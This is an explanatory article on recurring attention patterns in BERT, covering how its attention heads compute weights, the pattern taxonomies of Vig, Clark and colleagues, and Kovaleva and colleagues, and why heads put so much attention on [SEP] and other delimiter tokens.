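# Recurring attention patterns in BERT and its heavy attention to delimiter tokens

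## What is an attention map in BERT?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that researchers at Google released in October 2018. It turns each word or word fragment in a text into a vector, a list of numbers. Other programs use these vectors to classify the text, find the answer to a question in it, or compare it with another text. The standard "base" version contains 144 attention heads, parallel units that move information between the words of the input. For each input, every head computes an attention map, a square table of weights that shows how much each word draws on each of the others. Around 2019, researchers who plotted these maps found that the same few patterns kept recurring, and that many heads put most of their weight on punctuation and on marker tokens with no meaning of their own, above all the separator token, [SEP]. Researchers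 have disagreed ever since about what that attention does, or whether it does anything.

BERT dates from 2018, which makes it old for its field. It is an encoder, meaning that it represents a whole text at once, whereas the models behind chatbots are mostly decoders, which produce text one token after another. Encoders have developed more slowly than decoders since BERT, according to *UltraBERT* (2026). *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT among BERT's successors, and cites a matched comparison in which encoders did better at classification and retrieval and decoders did better at generation. The original BERT is still in use. The *BERT community* page on Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, shows 41.8 million downloads for the lower-case base version. The weights of that version are fixed, so a measurement from 2019 still holds for it, though it may not hold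 for newer models.

### Input and training

Before BERT processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A common word is one token, and a rarer word is split into several. The tokenizer then adds two kinds of special token, [CLS] (classification) at the start of the input and [SEP] after each of its one or two text segments. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) calls a segment a "sentence", but it can be any contiguous stretch of text, and in training it was typically much longer than a sentence.

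*Deconstructing BERT*, an early blog post by Jesse Vig on the model's attention, uses a sentence pair short enough to follow by hand: "I went to the store. / At the store, I bought fresh strawberries." The pair becomes 19 tokens.

| Position | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | [CLS] |
| 2–7 | i · went · to · the · store · (period) |
| 8 | [SEP] |
| 9–18 | at · the · store · (comma) · i · bought · fresh · straw · ##berries · (period) |
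| 19 | [SEP] |

The two hash signs mark a fragment that continues the token before it. Each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors for the token's identity, position and segment. The two [SEP] tokens therefore share an identity vector and initially differ only in position and segment. BERT gets word order only from the position vectors, apart from the coarse information in the segment vectors.

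Devlin and colleagues trained the model on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with two tasks at once. In one, masked word prediction, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and BERT has to predict the original token at each of those places from the context on both sides. If the program picks "bought" in the example, the clues include "i", "fresh" and "straw". Usually a mask token replaces the chosen word, but 10% of the time the program puts in a random token and another 10% of the time it leaves the word alone. Any ordinary-looking token could therefore be one BERT has to predict, so it has to keep a usable representation of all of them.

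The other task is next-sentence prediction, in which BERT predicts whether segment B follows segment A in the source text. In half the examples it does, and in the other half B is a random segment from elsewhere. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, a sentence about a man going to the store is paired with either its true continuation, about buying a gallon of milk, or an unrelated sentence about flightless penguins. BERT makes this prediction from the final vector at [CLS] alone, and the finished model is right 97% to 98% of the time.

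*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) points out that BERT's training program never masks [CLS] or [SEP]. Next-sentence prediction uses the final vector at [CLS], but neither training task makes a prediction from the final vector at [SEP]. [SEP] can therefore affect BERT's predictions only through what other tokens take from it by attention.

All this is pre-training. To use BERT for a task such as sentiment classification, a developer adds one output layer and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Attention maps can be taken from the model after either stage, and published studies differ in which they use. Clark and colleagues analysed the pre-trained model, while Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted maps from fine-tuned models into types in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*.

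### How a head computes its weights

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144 heads. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 384. Both use the transformer architecture, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

Take a single head, and let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ as it arrives at the layer. The head turns it into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each, using learned matrices $W$ and learned offsets $b$:

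$$q_i = x_iW^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_i = x_iW^K + b^K, \qquad v_i = x_iW^V + b^V$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector. Queries and keys settle how much each token attends to each other token. Value vectors are the material that the tokens contribute. The attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, in an input of $L$ tokens, is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad d = 64$$

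An attention head takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with every key, divides each product by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, exponentiates the results, and divides each by their total. The last two steps are the softmax function. If the components of $q$ and $k$ were independent with variance 1, their dot product would have variance 64, so a typical unscaled score would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into regions where its gradients are so small that training hardly changes it. Dividing by 8 brings the variance back to 1.

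If 19 tokens have equal scores, the softmax gives each one a weight of 1/19. If one token's scaled score is 2 above all the rest, it gets 29% of the attention. If it is 5 above, it gets 89%. Every other token still gets some attention, because an exponential is never zero.

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole input, so a token in BERT can attend to itself and to tokens on either side. In GPT-2, which is a decoder, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) expresses this difference by changing the number of keys in the same formula.

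The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A further learned matrix, $W^O$, carries this back to 768 dimensions, and the layer adds up the results of its 12 heads.

The weights $\alpha_{i1}, \dots, \alpha_{iL}$ are positive and must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Suppose a head links direct objects to their verbs. For "straw" and "##berries", the obvious target is "bought". There is no such target for "the", but the head must still distribute a full unit of attention from "the" over the 19 tokens.

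What happens to the output matters just as much. The layer does not replace $x_i$ with what the heads produce; it adds their output to $x_i$. This path around the heads is the residual connection:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_i^{(h)}W^{O(h)}\Big)$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings the numbers in the vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned rescaling. A feed-forward network, with its own residual connection, then processes each token separately. If a head's output for a token is close to zero, that head barely changes the token's representation.

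The residual connection adds an attention head's output to a token's existing representation, but sometimes the best thing the head could do is add nothing. It has no direct way to do this because the softmax prevents the attention weights from all being zero. The head can add little or nothing only if the weighted value vectors are small or cancel each other out. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) centres its analysis on this limitation.

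In BERT-base, most of an attention block's output for a token comes, on average, from that token itself, and attention maps describe only the smaller part that comes from other tokens. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output into these two parts and compared the lengths of the two vectors, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Going by attention weights alone, other tokens would account for 97% of the result. When the value vectors, residual connection and normalisation are included, the average drops to about 19%, and individual cases range from 1% to 61%.

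### Rows, columns and the uniform baseline

An attention map is the $L \times L$ array of the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for one head and one input. For the strawberry example, each map has 19 rows and 19 columns, for a total of 361 weights. BERT-base produces 144 such maps from those two short sentences, one per head. Darker cells usually stand for larger weights when a map is plotted.

A row shows where one token's attention goes. In one of the heads that Vig plots, layer 2, head 0, nearly all of the weight in the row for "i" falls on "went", the next token. In another, most of the row for "store" falls on columns 8 and 19, the two [SEP] tokens. (Head numbers need some care when comparing papers. Vig counts layers and heads from 0, Bondarenko and colleagues from 1.)

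A column shows how much attention one token receives, and from which tokens. Each of the 19 rows sums to 1, so the whole map sums to 19 and the average column total is 1, but a single column could in principle hold nearly all of the attention. If every token gave 60% of its attention to the final [SEP], column 19 would total 11.4 and the other eighteen columns would share 7.6. Column 19 would then appear on the plot as a dark vertical stripe, which is one of the recurring patterns.

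The natural baseline for judging whether a token gets a lot of attention is uniform attention, in which each of the $L$ tokens gets weight $1/L$. Here $L = 19$, so each token would get 1/19, or 5.3%, and the two [SEP] tokens together would get 2/19, or 10.5%. A head with uniform attention would average the 19 value vectors, so its output would be the same for every token.

The uniform-attention baseline depends on the length of the input. Clark and colleagues used Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, most of them at or near that length. At 128 tokens, uniform attention would give the two [SEP] tokens 1/64 of the total, or about 1.6%. A head that gave [SEP] 10% would be close to the baseline on Vig's strawberry sentences but at more than six times the baseline on the Wikipedia text. Short inputs also have proportionally more delimiters. In Vig's example, 6 of the 19 tokens are delimiters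 ([CLS], both [SEP] tokens, both periods and the comma), so even uniform attention would put almost a third of the total on them.

### Why people read the maps, and what can go wrong

Attention maps appealed to researchers because a weight seems to show directly what the model uses. Clark and colleagues called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight is how much one word counts in computing another word's next representation. Vaswani and colleagues had already mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention, and had printed maps in which heads seemed to track sentence structure. Reading a map also requires no extra training, since BERT already computes a table of weights for each head. The usual alternative was to train a second model, called a probe, to extract grammatical information from BERT's vectors, but then it was unclear how much of the result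 was due to the probe itself.

Early work also questioned whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that learned attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of which inputs mattered, and that substituting very different weights could yield the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the highest weight often mattered more than a lower one, but in many cases had no large effect on the decision. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), "Attention is not not Explanation" replied that the substitute weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones, so the case against attention remained unproved.

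That argument was about attention in general. BERT adds a difficulty because it has many layers with non-linear steps between them. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on the model, warns that the pattern in an individual head cannot give the full picture. Vig was also cautious, comparing visualizations to Rorschach tests and calling his own readings preliminary.

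Attention to [SEP] shows why attention maps need careful interpretation. Vig saw heads that gave most of their weight to the two [SEP] tokens, and suggested that this might be a way to pass sentence-level information to the individual words. Clark and colleagues saw the same kind of map but suspected that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to contribute. The map is consistent with both explanations because it shows only the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, while token $i$ receives $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ from token $j$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing. "Store" could give nine tenths of its attention to [SEP] and still receive more from the words that share the last tenth.

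## Which patterns recur, and how are they defined?

Three descriptions of BERT's attention maps appeared in 2019, and later papers mostly borrow their vocabulary. Vig named six patterns after inspecting the heads by eye. Clark and colleagues measured where each head attends on average over a thousand texts. Kovaleva and colleagues defined five types of map and trained an image classifier to count them. Raganato and Tiedemann's 2018 analysis of translation models had already described attention to the token itself, its neighbours and the end of the sentence.

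### Six patterns found by eye

Vig adapted an existing visualisation tool to pre-trained BERT-base, tried a range of inputs, and described six patterns in a blog post that was circulating by February 2019. For each pattern, the post shows one head's attention on the strawberry sentences.

1. *Next word.* Layer 2, head 0, does this everywhere except at the [SEP] tokens, which attend mostly to [CLS].
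2. *Previous word.* "Went" attends mostly to "i". This pattern is blurrier, and some of the attention leaks to other tokens, especially [SEP].
3. *Identical or related words.* The first "store" attends mostly to itself and to the second "store". Attention in this head is otherwise spread over many words.
4. *Identical or related words in the other sentence.* The second "store" attends to the first. Vig suggested that this could help with next-sentence prediction.
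5. *Words that predict the word.* "Straw" attends to "##berries" and "##berries" to "straw", though [CLS] also gets a good deal.
6. *Delimiters.* "Store" attends mostly to the two [SEP] tokens. Vig counted only [CLS] and [SEP] as delimiters and left out punctuation.

Vig admitted that some of these patterns were distinct and others partly subjective. Patterns 1, 2 and 6 depend only on a token's position or on whether it is a special token, so two readers will usually agree about them. For patterns 3 to 5, the reader has to decide whether two words are related. The example for pattern 5 is ambiguous because "straw" and "##berries" are neighbours, so a head that simply attended to adjacent tokens could produce the same two rows.

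Vig's post also does not report how many of the 144 heads follow any of the six patterns, though Vig mentions that the next-word pattern appears in several layers. Vig's April 2019 paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, added examples of one BERT head that attends within each sentence and another that attends to the other sentence.

### Position and spread, measured head by head

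Clark and colleagues used averages instead of inspection to identify attention patterns. They ran pre-trained BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs, with no words masked. For every head, they calculated the average attention weight on the current token, the previous token and the next token.

Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Five put more than half on the next token, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. These nine positional heads are about 6% of the 144 heads. Most heads give little attention to the current token.

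That count depends heavily on the cut-off. In a 128-token input, uniform attention gives each token less than 1% of the total. A head that gave 20% to the next token would exceed that baseline about 25-fold but still not be among the nine. Voita and colleagues, who studied translation models, instead called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, however large that weight was.

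The second measurement is of how widely a head spreads its attention. Clark and colleagues used entropy, which for token $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{ij}\ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum of $\ln L$ if the attention is uniform over all $L$ tokens. For 128 tokens the maximum is 4.85 nats. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly and typically gave no single word more than 10%. The output of such a head is roughly an average of the whole text's value vectors, which Clark and colleagues call a bag of vectors. They also measured entropy for the [CLS] row alone, which averaged 3.89 nats in the last layer, equivalent to an even split over about 49 tokens. They connect this with next-sentence prediction, for which [CLS] has to gather information from the whole input.

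Entropy measures how widely attention spreads but not where it goes. For a 128-token input with two segments of equal length, a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole input would have an entropy of 4.85, and one that spread it evenly over only the token's own segment would have an entropy of 4.16. These values are fairly close even though the two attention maps would look very different.

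Clark and colleagues also described many heads that attend to [SEP], [CLS], periods and commas, and a smaller number that follow particular grammatical relations or link mentions of the same person or thing.

### Five types of map

Kovaleva and colleagues looked at attention maps from both pre-trained and fine-tuned BERT, and cited Vig's post as an earlier observation of the same regularities. They defined their five types by appearance, with a short description and a sample picture of each. They gave no formulas, but idealised ones are easy to write for the first four types.

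In the **vertical** pattern, nearly all tokens attend to the same one or few tokens, so the rows are alike, with $\alpha_{ij} \approx a_j$ for every $i$. In the strawberry example, the vertical stripes would typically be columns 8 and 19, the two [SEP] tokens.

In the **diagonal** pattern, each token attends mainly to the one before or after it, so $\alpha_{i,i+1} \approx 1$ or $\alpha_{i,i-1} \approx 1$. In the example, "went" attends to "to", "to" attends to "the", and so on, which appears as a dark line one cell to the right of the main diagonal. This type covers both directions, which Vig and Clark et al. treat as separate patterns.

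The **vertical plus diagonal** pattern mixes the two, roughly as $\alpha_{ij} \approx \lambda a_j + (1-\lambda)\,[\,j = i \pm 1\,]$, where $\lambda$ is the share of attention on the vertical stripe and the bracket equals 1 for the chosen neighbour and 0 otherwise. Vig's previous-word head is a likely example, since "went" attends mainly to "i" and tokens also give some attention to [SEP].

**Block.** Each token spreads its attention about evenly over its own segment, so $\alpha_{ij} \approx 1/|S_i|$ if token $j$ is in the segment $S_i$ that contains token $i$, and about 0 otherwise. The first segment of the example runs from [CLS] to the first [SEP] and has 8 tokens, and the second has 11. A perfect block map would have an 8-by-8 square of cells at 12.5% and an 11-by-11 square at 9.1%, with the rest blank.

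A **heterogeneous** map has no distinct structure and varies a great deal with the input. For example, a head that links the two occurrences of "store" produces dark cells at row 6, column 11 and at row 11, column 6, but the dark cells would be elsewhere for another sentence.

In maps of the vertical type, the stripes nearly always fall on the delimiter tokens [CLS] and [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues expected to find some on ordinary words too. For every head, they added up the attention that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received and divided it by the length of the input. In a few fine-tuned heads, nouns, direct objects or negations received more attention than before fine-tuning, but the amounts were negligible compared with those for [CLS] and [SEP].

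The three schemes line up only in part:

| Where the attention goes | Vig | Clark and colleagues | Kovaleva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next or previous token | Patterns 1 and 2 | Nine positional heads | Diagonal |
| Delimiters | Pattern 6, without punctuation | Heads on [SEP], [CLS], periods and commas | Vertical |
| Delimiters and a neighbour | No separate pattern | No separate group | Vertical plus diagonal |
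| Broadly, within one segment | Not among the six | Not separated from other broad heads | Block |
| Broadly, over the whole input | Not among the six | High-entropy heads | No clear place |
| Particular related words | Patterns 3, 4 and 5 | Grammatical and coreference heads | Mostly heterogeneous |

The five-type scheme became the most widely used of the three. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports the same five patterns in a separate analysis of BERT's attention maps.

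### How Kovaleva and colleagues counted the types

To estimate how common each type is, the team fed random examples from several tasks to the corresponding fine-tuned models and labelled about 400 of the resulting maps by hand. Vertical maps made up 30% of the sample. The team then trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of model used to recognise images, to assign each map to one of the five types. The network had eight convolutional layers and reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. F1 combines precision (the share of maps given a label that belong to that type) with recall (the share of maps of that type that are given the label), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

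The classifier then sorted the maps for seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language-understanding tasks. The team used up to 1,000 validation examples per task. Each example yields 144 maps, so a full set of 1,000 yields 144,000. The share of maps classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% on MRPC to 61% on QQP. According to a post about the paper on the research group's blog, reprinted by TOPBOTS, at least a third of the heads simply attend to [SEP] and [CLS].

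MRPC and QQP, the two extremes, are both paraphrase tasks, in which the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. The kind of task therefore cannot explain why one share is nearly double the other. The datasets differ in size, with 5,800 examples for MRPC and 400,000 for QQP, but nobody has shown that this explains the gap. A single figure for BERT hides this variation between datasets. Rogers and colleagues summarise the result as less than 50% of heads being heterogeneous, which is wrong for QQP. The blog post's wording, "in most cases", is more accurate.

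The classifier's errors also affect the percentages. Kovaleva and colleagues report its score for the labelled maps and mention no separate test set, so it may do worse on new maps. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) trained a smaller, six-layer network on the same 400 maps and got an F1 of 0.81. They also labelled 600 maps in which each attention weight is multiplied by the length of the vector it applies to, and the F1 on those was 0.74. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) instead grouped maps by clustering, without hand labels.

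### Why the heterogeneous share is called an upper bound

Kovaleva and colleagues estimated by elimination how many heads might capture linguistic information. A head can produce a diagonal map from word order alone, and a vertical map just by recognising the delimiters. They attributed both patterns, and the mixture of the two, to pre-training. The remaining maps, which are heterogeneous, change with the words. Some of these may track grammar or meaning, while others may not track any recognisable linguistic structure. On this argument, the heterogeneous share is an upper bound on the share of linguistically informative heads. The team limited the claim to structure "beyond adjacency and separator tokens".

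The paper is less clear about block maps. Its text singles out the heterogeneous type as likely to capture linguistic features, but the caption to the sample maps lists both block and heterogeneous maps as ones that may encode semantic and syntactic information. Including block maps would raise the bound.

The bigger difficulty is that a grammatical head may not look heterogeneous. Clark and colleagues found that in head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. On the strawberry input, two rows would then point to "bought" and most of the others to the [SEP] columns. Someone labelling that map by eye would probably call it vertical, so one of the most clearly grammatical heads in BERT would not count towards the bound. Prasanna and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, later described the share of heterogeneous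 maps as only "a crude upper bound estimate".

### Where the categories blur

The heterogeneous class takes every map that fits none of the other four types, which makes the list exhaustive, as Kovaleva and colleagues say. Vig's patterns 3 and 4 both fall into it, as would a map of pure noise. The definition, "highly variable depending on the specific input", describes how a head behaves over many inputs, but the classifier receives one map at a time. It can therefore detect only whether that map looks irregular, not whether it would change with the input.

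Inputs with an unfamiliar structure can produce patterns outside the five types. In *Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model*, Chen, Trabelsi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large to rank data tables for a search query. Their inputs contain many segments, with a [SEP] after the query, after each caption or title and after each selected piece of the table. They plotted every attention map for one random test example and found all five types and two others. Some maps in the higher layers looked like grids. In those layers the [SEP] tokens had almost identical vectors and so attended in almost identical ways, which produced matching horizontal lines as well as vertical ones. Other maps looked like scatter plots, with small, sparse blocks where a head linked particular segments to each other. A five-way classifier would have to label the grids vertical or heterogeneous,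 and neither label would describe them fully.

The meaning of "block" has changed. In the 2019 paper, it is attention within a sentence "for the tasks with two distinct sentences", identified by two squares on the attention map. The reprint on TOPBOTS defines it as "more-or-less uniform attention to all tokens in a sequence", and Prasanna and colleagues use a similar definition, uniform attention over a sentence. If the input has only one segment, the two squares become a single square that covers the entire map. A block map is then the same as uniform attention and doesn't show that the head responds to segment boundaries. For SST-2, a GLUE task with single-sentence inputs, a "block" label can therefore only have the second meaning.

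*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) kept the original meaning of the block pattern and so reports no block heads for SST-2. *The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) worked with single sentences and dropped the block type, leaving four types. When the input has two segments, the block pattern does seem to reflect how information moves. *Telling BERT's full story* traced each layer's vectors back to the input tokens that contributed to them. In this analysis, the vertical and diagonal patterns faded, but the blocks stayed visible in the early layers and disappeared after layer 4. The early layers apparently gather context mostly from within a segment.

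Diagonal maps raise a different problem, because related words in English are so often adjacent. In the strawberry example, a head that always attended to the next token would make five correct grammatical links by position alone, joining both subjects to their verbs ("i" to "went" and "i" to "bought"), both articles to their nouns, and "fresh" to the start of "strawberries". Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that link verbs with subjects, or nouns with pronouns, but the candidates they found had diagonal maps, and they could not separate the grammatical relation from attention to neighbours. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) defines the diagonal pattern as one that may come from either syntax between neighbouring words or adjacency learned in pre-training.

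One way to distinguish the two is to compare an attention head with a rule that uses only position. Clark and colleagues took sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with hand-annotated grammar and treated the word that got the most attention as the head's prediction of the governing word. They compared these predictions with those of the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

| Relation | Attention head (layer-number) | Head's accuracy | Best fixed rule |
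|---|---|---|---|
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |
| Adjective to noun | 4-10 | 75.6% | 68.3% (next word) |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% (next word) |
| Determiner to noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| Direct object to verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% (two words back) |

Head 4-10 is no more accurate than a positional rule for nouns that modify nouns, but it is right twice as often as the rule for passive auxiliaries, where the next word is usually the wrong choice. The head can therefore look purely positional on one sentence and grammatical on another, depending on the constructions each contains. Kovaleva and colleagues suggested studying languages that put the verb last or have free word order, where grammatically related words are next to each other less often than in English.

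Pande and colleagues measured the overlap. For each role, they listed the tokens a head should attend to. For the local role, these were the tokens within about two positions, and for the syntactic role, the tokens in certain grammatical relations to the current one. They divided the average weight on the listed tokens by the average weight on all tokens, so uniform attention gives a score of 1. They assigned a head a role if a statistical test over 1,000 inputs showed that its mean score was above 3. Unlike the five types, these roles are not mutually exclusive. On average over four GLUE tasks, 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8%. With a finer list of nine roles, one head in layer 7 had eight of them on QNLI, a question-answering task.

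The same study also leaves unclear whether a type belongs to a map or to a head. Kovaleva and colleagues labelled single maps but described the results as percentages of heads. Because the percentages are pooled, a heterogeneous share of 32% could equally mean that 46 of the 144 heads always produce irregular maps or that every head produces one for about a third of its inputs. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* (2020), which sorts attention in speech models into global, vertical and diagonal, assigns each category to a whole head because a head's maps stayed in the same category from one recording to the next.

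Pande and colleagues found that a BERT head's score for a role could vary widely between inputs, with a few extreme values pulling up the average. One head averaged at least 3 but failed the test, so a simple average would have given it a role that the evidence did not support. Perez and Reinauer therefore labelled every head separately for each sentence. Their labels did not match groups based on the topology of the attention weights, such as which tokens form connected clusters or loops. This is weak evidence against the types, however, because the topological features ignore token order, and without order a diagonal looks like any other chain of tokens.

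## How does a head produce a stripe, a diagonal or a block?

The shape of an attention map depends on what determines the score between two tokens. If the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ depends only on $j$, all the rows are alike and the map shows a vertical stripe. If the score depends on the offset $j-i$, the map shows a diagonal, and if it depends on whether the two tokens share a segment, the map shows a block. If the score depends on the content of both tokens, the map changes with the text and looks heterogeneous. All heads use the same formula, so the differences between their maps come from their learned weights and input vectors.

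### Expanding the score

With vectors written as rows, the product of a query and a key multiplies out to

$$q_i k_j^\top = \underbrace{x_i M x_j^\top}_{\text{depends on } i \text{ and } j} + \underbrace{b^Q W^{K\top} x_j^\top}_{\text{depends only on } j} + \underbrace{x_i W^Q b^{K\top} + b^Q b^{K\top}}_{\text{same for every } j}, \qquad M = W^Q W^{K\top}$$

The last two terms have no effect on the map. They add the same amount to every score in row $i$, so exponentiation turns them into a common factor that cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The key bias $b^K$ occurs only in these two terms, so BERT would compute the same maps without it. The query bias $b^Q$ also appears in the second term, which adds the same amount to every score in column $j$. If that amount is large for one token, the map has a stripe in that token's column.

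Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, derived this split and noted that BERT's original code includes both biases, which the 2017 transformer formula omits. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested it on models based on RoBERTa-large, a retrained relative of BERT, by replacing the biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. On the sentiment task SST-2, random key biases left accuracy unchanged at 96.4%, while random query biases reduced it to 70.1%. In the expansion, a random query bias adds arbitrary stripes to every map, so the experiment shows that these models are sensitive to column scores. It does not show how much of a trained model's stripes come from the bias.

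A head can also produce a stripe without a query bias. Let $\bar q$ be the average query in an input. Its contribution to the raw score, $\bar q \cdot k_j$, again depends only on $j$ and equals the average raw score in column $j$. This contribution dominates if all the queries are close to $\bar q$. For tokens $i$ and $i'$, the scaled scores in column $j$ differ by at most $\lVert q_i - q_{i'}\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert/8$, so similar queries give similar rows.

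Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, gave this column score its own parameter. They worked with vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches, and added to each head's scores a learned number for each token, the same for all queries. After fine-tuning, these numbers approximated each column's average raw score, more closely in deeper layers, although nothing in the training required them to.

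### From BERT's embeddings to the shapes

Ignoring normalisation, the input to the first layer is $x_i = t_i + p_i + g_i$, the sum of the vectors for the token's identity, position and segment. Substituting this into the expansion gives nine terms with $M$ and three with $b^Q$. Five of these twelve terms correspond to familiar attention patterns.

| Term | What it matches | Shape if it dominates |
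|---|---|---|
| $b^Q W^{K\top} t_j^\top$ | The shared query and a token's identity | Stripe on every copy of a token, such as both [SEP] tokens |
| $b^Q W^{K\top} p_j^\top$ | The shared query and a position | Stripe at a fixed place in the input |
| $p_i M p_j^\top$ | Two positions | Diagonal |
| $g_i M g_j^\top$ | Two segments | Block |
| $t_i M t_j^\top$ | Two token identities | Heterogeneous |

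Since [CLS] is always at position 1, a stripe there could come from its identity or from its position. (In GPT-2, the key of the first position aligns with the query bias, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026).)

The table leaves out the two terms that match a word with a position. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted each term separately for a pre-trained BERT on a sample of sentences. The two word-position terms looked uniform, which makes sense because almost any word can occur at almost any position. So, to a first approximation, position and content contribute to the score separately.

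**Blocks** are the simplest case, because with two segments the segment term can take only four values. If each token's score is 3 higher for its own segment than for the other, a token in the first segment of the 19-token strawberry example gives that segment 94% of its attention, compared with 42% under uniform attention. The map then shows two squares. If tokens in both segments had higher scores for the first, it would show a broad vertical band instead. Another two-valued signal can have a similar effect. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes block-like maps in a model whose input consists only of 0s and 1s, and suggests that they arise because nearby positions have similar embeddings, so most of the variation comes from the token's value.

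**Diagonals** are harder, because BERT's position vectors encode absolute positions and the head needs an offset. Waves offer one way to get it. Suppose the position vectors contain the pair $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$, a point that moves round a circle as $i$ increases. If $W^Q$ turns this pair forward by one step and $W^K$ leaves it alone, their contribution to the score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(j-i-1)\big)$$

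which is largest at $j=i+1$, the next token. Turning the pair backward would select the previous token.

BERT learns its position vectors, so they need not be wave-like. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that Yamamoto and Matsuzaki found RoBERTa's position vectors do become wave-like in training and help to give nearby tokens high scores. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) tested whether a linear classifier could tell from position vectors which of two positions comes first, and BERT's vectors did comparatively poorly. This result does not rule out a next-token head, because the fixed waves of the original transformer also did worse than GPT-2's learned vectors on this test, even though they encode offsets exactly.

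**Heterogeneous** maps can arise when $M$ gives high scores to pairs of tokens with similar vectors. *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) plotted part of this matrix for heads in four layers of BERT-base and found that in many of them the largest entries lie on the matrix's diagonal (not the diagonal of the attention map). If those entries are positive, each token gives high scores to tokens that resemble it, as in the head where one "store" attends to the other. But the plots show absolute values, so the entries could be negative, in which case similar tokens would get low scores.

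### A four-token example

Take the tokens [CLS], "i", "went" and [SEP], with queries and keys of only two numbers each and no division by 8.

For the stripe, the queries are (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 2). The shared 3 is the query bias. The keys are (0, 1) for the first three tokens and (1, 1) for [SEP]. Their shared second coordinate, 1, is the key bias.

For the diagonal, the four positions are spaced a quarter-turn apart on a circle, so the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each position's query is 3 times the key of the next position around the circle.

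| Attending token | Stripe: scores | Stripe: weights | Diagonal: scores | Diagonal: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 0, 3, 0, −3 | 5%, 91%, 5%, 0% |
| i | 1, 1, 1, 4 | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | −3, 0, 3, 0 | 0%, 5%, 91%, 5% |
| went | −1, −1, −1, 2 | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 0, −3, 0, 3 | 5%, 0%, 5%, 91% |
| [SEP] | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 3, 0, −3, 0 | 91%, 5%, 0%, 5% |

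In the stripe example, the raw scores in any two rows differ only by a constant, so the attention weights are the same in every row. In the diagonal example, [SEP] has no next token, and its attention wraps round to [CLS]. Vig's next-word head also attends from [SEP] to [CLS], but the wrapping in this example comes from placing only four positions on one circle and probably doesn't explain what BERT does.

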